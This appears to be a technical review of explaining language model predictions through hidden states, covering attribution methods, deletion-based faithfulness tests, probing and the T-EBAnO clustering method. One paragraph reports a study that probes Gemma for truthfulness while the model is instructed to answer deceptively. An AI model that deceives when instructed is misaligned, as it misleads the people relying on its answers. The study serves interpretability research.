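# Using Intermediate Hidden-Layer Representations to Explain Language Model Predictions

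## How language models compute in layers, and how word-level explanations are tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next words or, after further training, to labels such as "positive". Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes input through a stack of similar processing blocks called layers. Each layer passes its results to the next as vectors of numbers called hidden states. Anyone who has the model's weights (its learned parameters) can inspect these hidden states.

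Explanation methods estimate which words of an input led to a prediction. Many change the input and observe how the output changes. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) objected in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that the usual methods ignore intermediate layers "that might contain rich information for interpretation", and many later methods use hidden states for that reason. To judge whether this helps, we need to know what the layers compute, and we need a test that separates good explanations from bad ones.

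### One review, layer by layer

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as their example. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it keeps every word whole, this review becomes seven tokens: five words and two commas. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers for each vocabulary entry, so it starts with seven vectors.

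Attention and a feed-forward network then update every vector in every layer. Attention moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each attention head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at the positions it can attend to, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of transformed versions of those vectors. A head working at "movie" may put most of its weight on "gorgeous", which adds information from that word to the vector at "movie". The feed-forward network works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

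The layer adds both results to what was already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l)

where hᵢ(l) is the hidden state of token position i after layer l, aᵢ(l) is the attention output and fᵢ(l) the feed-forward output. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each operation and early ones applied after it. The running sum is the residual stream. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Layer 9 can use something that layer 3 worked out only if layer 3 added it to the stream. This is the main attraction of hidden states for anyone explaining a prediction, since nothing gets from the words to the output without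 passing through them.

How a model turns its last layer's output into a prediction depends on the kind of model. *BERT* (2018) introduced the model behind much of the early research on explanations. BERT learns by filling in masked words from the context on both sides, and developers then fine-tune it (train it further) for a task such as sentiment classification. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 768 numbers per hidden state and 110 million parameters (*EmotionX-HSU*, 2019). BERT puts a special classification token before the text and a separator after it, so the review occupies nine positions. After layer 12, the output head computes one logit for "positive" and one for "negative" from the hidden state at the classification token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A lead of about 1.27 for "positive" becomes a probability of 0.78, the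 figure in Basu and Chakraborty's example. The output head doesn't directly use the other eight final vectors, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports evidence that they and the intermediate layers hold useful context that the classification token loses.

A model that predicts the next word, such as Llama or GPT, lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. To classify the review's sentiment, a user places it inside an instruction that ends with "Sentiment:". The output head, here the unembedding matrix, converts the last hidden state at the final position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, including "positive" and "negative". Because there are so many possible answers, researchers often ask a contrastive question, such as which words favoured "positive" over "negative". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compute all their attributions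 contrastively in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*.

The last hidden state is a sum, so the logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling and split the logit into one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. These terms can't be recovered from the probability 0.78 alone.

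### What a word-level explanation can draw on

A word-level explanation gives each input word a number, called its attribution, for one prediction. For the review, it might give "gorgeous" 0.12, "witty" 0.07 and "a" 0. Some methods return only a selection of words, called a rationale. If the tokenizer has split a word, the method has to combine the scores of the pieces.

These methods can have four levels of access to a model, though discussions of them often contrast only "all layers" with "the output alone". The counts below are for the nine-position review in BERT-base.

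| What the method reads | Numbers it has to work with | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities only | 2 | A way to submit text and see scores |
| Last hidden state only | 768 at the classification token | The weights, or a service that returns the vector |
| One chosen intermediate layer | 6,912 over all positions | The weights |
| Several or all layers | Up to 82,944 | The weights |

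A method that reads only the last hidden state does use the model's internal representations, but it captures only the information that remains after the final layer, not how earlier layers produced it. Reading a single intermediate layer requires someone to choose which one.

Gradients fit awkwardly into this scheme. The gradient at the input measures how far the output would move for a tiny change in each number of a word's embedding. Computing it takes the weights, and the calculation multiplies together the sensitivities of every layer from the last to the first. All layers therefore shape the result, yet the user sees no hidden state. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard this as a virtue. For an input g, an output f and an intermediate result h, the chain rule gives

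∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g

and the left-hand side does not contain h at all. They call h an implementation detail, and they require that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, whatever goes on inside. Du and colleagues put back-propagation among the methods that ignore intermediate layers. That is accurate about what such a method reports, though not about what it computes.

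For a commercial model behind an interface, only the top row of the table may be available. Researchers can instead explain an open model and hope that the closed one behaves similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well attributions agree between models. Median agreement was 0.451 when the researchers deleted whole sentences but only 0.168 when they deleted single words, so another model's attributions are a poor substitute at the word level.

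### The usual comparison methods

Most papers that use hidden states compare their methods with the same few alternatives, the simplest of which is occlusion. Occlusion removes a word, or replaces it with something neutral, and takes the fall in probability as that word's attribution. If removing "gorgeous" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.70, the word's attribution would be 0.08. Du and colleagues warn that a replacement can introduce evidence of its own. Occlusion also misses redundant words, because when either of two adjectives would be enough for the same prediction, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

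LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes random combinations of words from a text to make many shortened versions. It runs the model on each version and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and LIME limits their number to keep the explanation short. Reading the explanations alone can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on header words such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

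SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its rule from game theory. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one and noting how much the output changes as each arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and n is the number of words. The values add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the starting value, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Computing them exactly requires 2ⁿ versions of the text, which is 32 for five words and more than a quadrillion for fifty, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of these versions. One variant, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights. For a five-word text, it weights each version with one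 or four words left at 0.2, and each version with two or three left at 0.067.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs a defect of the plain gradient. Take a function that rises with x up to x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, which suggests that x does not matter, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (for text, often a vector of zeros) to the actual input x, and multiplies by the distance:

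IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. For text, a token's score is the sum of the results over the dimensions of its embedding. The scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

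Formal requirements alone do not determine which attribution is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire change in output to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each input. They say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

Raw attention uses the attention weights themselves as scores, often those of the last layer. It takes almost no extra computation, and it draws on the model's internals, though it uses the mixing proportions rather than the hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues note that the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Also, by the later layers, the position of "gorgeous" already contains information from its neighbours. Attention rollout tries to account for this by chaining the weights of all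 layers.

### Faithful or merely convincing

These methods frequently disagree, and picking the explanation that looks most sensible does not work as a way to choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. They worry that a judge could see a model's forecast of reoffending together with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

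Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need one. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show which words it had used. The two researchers do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs.

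Word scores also carry an assumption of their own, that words contribute separately. In "not good" they plainly do not.

### Deletion tests

The common substitute for human judgement is to hold an explanation to its own claim. If the top-ranked words produced the prediction, taking them out should change it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made two such measures standard:

comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the top words

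sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability with only the top words

Suppose an explanation ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest in a review that scores 0.78. If removing them leaves "a witty movie" with a score of 0.66, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.12, and higher is better. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, the two words alone score 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, and lower is better. The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting with an empty text, which scores 0.50 here, and adding words in ranked order. With a good ranking, the score might rise to 0.64 after "gorgeous" and 0.72 after "seductive", while a ranking headed by "a" and "movie" would keep it near 0.50 for the first two steps. The area under the curve of these scores summarizes the whole ranking in one number.

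DeYoung and colleagues compared several methods on film reviews, using a classifier built on BERT. They measured each method's agreement with the words human annotators had marked, and averaged its deletion scores over several cut-offs.

| Method | Agreement with human marking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
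| Simple gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed most with the annotators. LIME agreed with them hardly more than random scores did, but it scored best on both deletion measures. Basu and Chakraborty tested three newer models on about 400 examples each and found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human marking, though samples of that size could have missed a weak one.

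Raw deletion scores are also flawed, because removing words nearly always damages a prediction, whichever words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. In their example, the two adjectives preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal and beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. Across seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 deletion settings. Most of these failures came from gradient methods that ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest.

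Deletion remains a standard check on newer models, often with units larger than words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from the inputs of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracks the probability of the original answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both ERASER measures to free text by checking whether the newly generated passage still implies the original sentence. This limits how high the deletion score can go, because a model can often write much the same thing from memory after its source is deleted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that there are other definitions of faithfulness and that they are not equivalent. One requires the attributions to add up to the change in output, which integrated gradients satisfies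 by construction.

### The objection from unnatural text

Deleting words from a film review can leave a fragment such as "gorgeous seductive". A model may respond oddly to such a fragment because it saw nothing like it in training, so the fall in probability reflects both the loss of important words and the effect of broken text. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for altered images in 2017. Hase, Xie and Bansal give the fullest version of the argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). In their example, BERT is fine-tuned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and its predictions are explained by replacing each word with a mask token. Every altered input is then the same single mask, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model's response to it depends largely on arbitrary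 factors such as the random starting weights, and these affect every attribution because each is calculated as a difference from that response.

Hase and colleagues concede that, for one fixed model, the replacement caused the drop. They object that people take an attribution to reflect what the model learned, when part of it reflects the random seed.

The objection also applies to explanation methods. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all run the model on text with words removed or masked. Integrated gradients evaluates the model at points between a word's embedding and the baseline, and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) shows that these points can lie far from any real word. Using a path that stays closer to real words raised comprehensiveness, which is itself measured by deleting words, from 0.237 to as much as 0.292 on a BERT sentiment model.

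Changing how words are removed can reverse the result of a test. When Basu and Chakraborty replace the removed words in their example with words from other texts instead of just deleting them, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%. In their experiments, attention scores for Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher percentage. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting them when they agree.

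A softer form of deletion blanks out each word's embedding at random, with probabilities that depend on the word's attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that existing versions are biased toward methods with higher average scores, which keep more text and can look more sufficient for that reason alone. In a ten-word text, for example, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps six words and one whose scores average 0.3 keeps three. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text. After that correction, no method dominated on sufficiency in their tests with Llama and Mistral models.

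Hase and colleagues propose changing the training instead. They add a copy of each example with most of its words removed, so that the model becomes familiar with reduced text. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea in its definition of faithfulness, which accepts only alterations that training has prepared the model for. This approach suits developers who control training, but an auditor needs to know about the model already in use, and retraining produces a different one.

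Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh make the altered text natural without changing the model. They mask the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps to reverse the label. The review might then read "a tedious, witty, seductive movie". If the prediction does not flip, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. They rate an explanation as more faithful if it needs less masking to flip the prediction.

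They also measured how often altering a text makes it unnatural, which they defined as the model assigning it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, erasing tokens produced unnatural text in 20% to 81% of cases, depending on the explanation method that chose the tokens. Replacing them with mask tokens did so in more than 93% of cases, while the editors' versions were unnatural in less than 11%. For the same model fine-tuned on the sentiment task, no kind of removal produced unnatural text in more than 2.3% of cases. The objection is therefore much weaker for the fine-tuned classifiers of the BERT era than for the general-purpose models that have replaced them.

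With natural edits, simple methods did best on the fine-tuned model. On short film reviews, with one of the editors, choosing words by gradient size meant masking 33.5% of the text to flip the label, compared with 44.6% for random choice. Kernel SHAP (44.1%) and integrated gradients (45.7%, with a coarse five-step average) were no better than chance. On the instruction-tuned model the differences were smaller, and for news topics no method consistently beat random choice. The editor may itself introduce errors, since it may flip a label through some shortcut in the classifier. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh have tried the procedure only on classification.

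## What information the intermediate layers hold that the output lacks

Methods that use hidden states start from the claim that the output is too narrow a view. Researchers usually test this claim with probes.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of a model distinguishes past from present tense. They run several thousand sentences through the model, save the layer-6 hidden state at each verb and label it with the verb's tense. They train the probe on most of these examples, keeping the model's weights fixed, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows where the property is easy to predict.

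The simplest probes are linear. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use one with an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is a hidden state, the same row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct class, and λ (0.01 in the experiments) is a penalty that keeps the weights in W small. Multiplying a new hidden state by W gives a score for every class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score.

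High probe accuracy means that a simple calculation can distinguish the classes using the hidden states. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't use. Neither result shows whether the model uses the property.

### Words and their endings

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They looked for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (in this case, past tense). In English, linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth. The steepest English fall was from 0.9 to 0.3, in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT. In Turkish, accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in nearly every case, whatever the layer. The same pattern appeared in old and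 new models and before and after instruction training.

Word-level explanations often treat the vector at "gorgeous" as if it stood for the word "gorgeous". That is reasonable in layer 2, but by the last layer a linear probe may no longer clearly identify the word from the vector.

### Do middle layers represent a text better?

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, asked which layer gives the most useful summary of a whole text. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next word, as well as BERT and Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running state. They used each layer's hidden states in turn as input to 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, covering classification, sentence similarity, clustering, reranking and deciding whether two texts match. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement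 ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

Skean and colleagues explain this as a balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise. They measure compression with an entropy. For a single text, they compare every token's vector with every other and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting table, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th eigenvalue in the total, the entropy is

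S = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If the seven token vectors of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" all pointed the same way, the entropy S would be 0. If they were equally long and at right angles to each other, S would reach its maximum of log 7, or about 1.95. Low entropy therefore means strong compression. A second measure, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. The test for invariance adds random typos and split words to two copies of a text, then checks whether a layer places the copies close together and apart from other texts.

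In Pythia-410M, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger Pythia models. All the measures were strongly associated with task scores across Pythia-410M's layers. But compression does not fully explain why middle layers outperform the last one, because BERT's middle layers also do so even though BERT compresses very little. LiDAR, one of the invariance measures, was lowest in Pythia's middle layers, although a higher value is supposed to mean greater stability.

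The advantage is also smaller in a later test on newer models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 24 classification tasks on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Moving the probe on the residual stream from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. At 60% depth, probing the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward network instead of the residual stream raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The tasks may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, because most of the tasks that Skean and colleagues used compare vectors directly, whereas a trained probe can compensate for an awkward arrangement of the last layer's vectors. Still, the case for using a middle layer is weaker for current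 models than the 16% figure suggests, and a method that reads only the residual stream may be reading the wrong part of the layer.

### Hidden states compared with logits

Both of those studies compare a middle layer with the last hidden state, which is itself a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compare it directly with the output. They gave three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B) pictures of three to ten geometric objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained probes to recover facts about the picture from different stages of computing the one-word answer. Some facts were about the object in the question, such as its size, and others were about the rest of the scene.

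The stages were the hidden states, the highest final logits, and the scores that a tuned lens gives to "yes" and "no" after each layer. (A tuned lens is a learned translation from a hidden state to vocabulary scores.) These were the results of linear probes for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
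| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at all layers | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many final logits as there are tuned-lens scores | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost nothing about the object's colour or shape, so an explanation that uses only those logits has little information to work with. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the top 66 to 82 final logits (two for each layer of the model) recover about as much as the tuned-lens scores, and for colour they recover as much as the hidden state. Results on ordinary photographs were similar. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's hidden states could tell with 0.94 accuracy whether the photograph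 contained a person. Accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, with the two answer logits and 0.92 with several hundred logits.

Much of the narrowness, then, comes from reading only a small part of the output. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that the last layer's hidden state was usually about as informative as the best layer's, so going back to earlier layers recovered little. But reading more of the output is not always possible. A sentiment classifier with two classes has only two logits, and the interfaces of commercial models often show users at most 20 per token. Under that 20-logit limit, colour accuracy for Qwen fell to 0.48 at best and accuracy on the unmentioned person to 0.58.

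Many of the recovered facts have no bearing on the answer. For example, the number of cubes behind a blue sphere does not affect whether the picture contains a blue sphere, yet the hidden state holds information about both. An explanation of the answer has to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and probe accuracy does not show which are relevant.

### Control tasks

A probe can also reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. Given enough examples, it may simply memorise that "movie" is a noun, using the hidden state only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurs. "Movie" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised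 them. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have done most of it by memorization. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may have scored well because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

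Researchers still use this check on newer models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. Li and Subramani found selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages, but close to zero for lemmas. This is unsurprising because finding a lemma, like the control task, largely requires remembering one answer for each word. Their lemma results therefore show that early layers identify words, but give little evidence of whether those layers group "walk" with "walked".

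Even a highly selective probe may detect information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as tense or the subject's number, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property from the hidden states and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since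 any large change to a vector is likely to make predictions somewhat worse.

In this first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted correctly 94.0% of the time. Probes identified broad part of speech (noum, verb and so on) with 92.3% accuracy. Erasing that property cut word prediction accuracy to 61.9%, while erasing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Probes also identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common class, but erasing that property left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged at 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much erasure reduced word prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

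Those erasures came after BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues also hid the word from BERT and erased from its earlier layers information about where phrases begin. This hurt prediction most at layers 5 and 7, so a property can be unused at the end because the model has already used it. In the same setting, erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, yet probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. If a layer is chosen for an explanation because a probe scores best there, the property could matter little at that layer.

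The original erasure method removed more information than necessary. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared that method with two that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all other examples to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets. Accuracy without erasure was 94.1%.

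| Erasure method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal (original) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, the original method lowered performance less than random removal did, so its result isn't evidence of what BERT used. The gentler methods again support the conclusion that BERT uses all three, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing broad part of speech lowered performance by 32 points in the original experiment and by 4 to 7 points with the gentler methods.

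Erasure methods remove only what a linear probe can find, and erasing one property may also remove others that usually occur with it. The altered vector may also be one that the model would never produce, a problem similar to that of unnatural input text. Comparing against the removal of a random direction helps with this, but removing a random direction may disrupt the model less than removing a meaningful one.

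### The same gap in newer models

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B while the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They split the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 that most affected the answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the True/False answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing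 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative than the larger effect of the shared ones, which were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them.

Models differ in how strongly the information that can be read from their hidden states influences their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered hierarchical relations between concepts from all four models it tested. The directions that carried this information influenced word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a case in Gemma where a linear readout worked but steering, which pushes hidden states along a chosen direction, failed to control the model's behaviour. The paper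 does not establish whether this result is specific to Gemma or to tasks with numerical answers.

These experiments all concern general properties, such as tense or truth, across many inputs. None of them scores the words of a particular text or tests such scores by deletion. They show that hidden states contain information that the output lacks, and that models use only some of it. A method that reads hidden states can pick up both the used and the unused information. It will give more faithful explanations than occlusion or LIME only if it can keep the unused information out of its scores, and probe accuracy is not evidence that it can.

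## T-EBAnO and LACOAT: grouping words by their hidden representations

A method can keep unused information in the hidden states out of its scores by computing the scores from something else. T-EBAnO (Text-Explaining BlAck-box mOdels), developed at the Polytechnic University of Turin, does this, although Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022) give a different reason for reading hidden states. In *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, they argue that all layers contribute to a prediction, so an explanation can be trusted only if it draws on "all the knowledge hidden along with the layers".

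T-EBAnO looks for a small group of words whose removal changes the prediction. LIME and SHAP also remove words in combination, but they give each word a separate score, and in a long text any single word may have little effect. In an example from Ventura and colleagues, BERT classifies "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." as negative with a probability of 0.99. Removing the first sentence has no measurable effect, because the second is enough for the same prediction, but removing "awful" and "bad" together changes the prediction to positive.

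A text of 20 words has more than a million possible groups of words, so an explanation method needs a way to choose which ones to try. T-EBAnO tries groups of words that have similar hidden states.

### How T-EBAnO finds and scores groups

Ventura and colleagues call the grouping step multi-layer word embedding. For BERT-base, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the text through the model and save the hidden states after layers 9, 10, 11 and 12.
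2. Add up the four vectors at each token position.
3. If the tokenizer has split a word, average the vectors of its pieces, so that every word has one vector.
4. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which they differ most.
5. Sort the words into K clusters with K-means. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the assignments settle.
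6. Repeat step 5 for every K from 2 to about √(n + 1), where n is the number of words.
7. Delete one cluster at a time from the text, run the model on the remaining words and record the new probability.

For a review of 224 words, the largest K is 15. The divisions for K = 2 through 15 contain 2 + 3 + … + 15 = 119 clusters in total, and each cluster requires one more run of the model. T-EBAnO can also delete two clusters from the same division together.

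The score of a cluster is its normalized Perturbation Influence Relation, or nPIR. It compares p, the probability of the predicted class for the full text, with q, the probability of the same class after the deletion:

ΔI = p − q

SRI = p/q + q/p

nPIR = softsign(ΔI × SRI), where softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

ΔI is the ordinary drop in probability that deletion tests measure. SRI becomes large when one probability is many times the other. Falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.10 to 0.01 are both drops of 0.09, but the first gives an nPIR of 0.15 and the second 0.48. The softsign function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the deletion made the class more probable. Ventura and colleagues call a group highly influential if its nPIR is at least 0.5. If the class probability starts at 0.99, nPIR reaches 0.5 when the probability falls to about 0.56, so deleting a highly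 influential group does not always change the predicted label.

Deleting most of a text will usually change the prediction too, which would make a poor explanation. T-EBAnO therefore ranks clusters by a feature informative score that also rewards small size:

FIS = max(0.6 × nPIR + 0.4 × (1 − k/n), 0)

Here k is the number of words in the cluster. The paper's example is the nine-word text "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me", which a sentiment model classifies as positive with a probability of about 0.99. The largest K is 3, so there are five clusters to test.

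| Division | Words in the cluster | nPIR | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.861 |
| K = 2 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| K = 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| K = 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| K = 3 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

The best cluster scores 0.6 × 0.990 + 0.4 × 6/9 = 0.861 for K = 2 and 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 7/9 = 0.911 for K = 3. T-EBAnO returns the two words in the K = 3 cluster as its explanation. Deleting them lowers the probability from 0.99 to about 0.001.

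The cluster in the last row has no influence, yet it outscores the cluster above it because the formula favors smaller clusters. In a text of 100 words, a single irrelevant word would score 0.396, slightly more than a group of 50 words with an nPIR of 0.3. Users should therefore check the nPIR of the winning cluster before treating it as an explanation.

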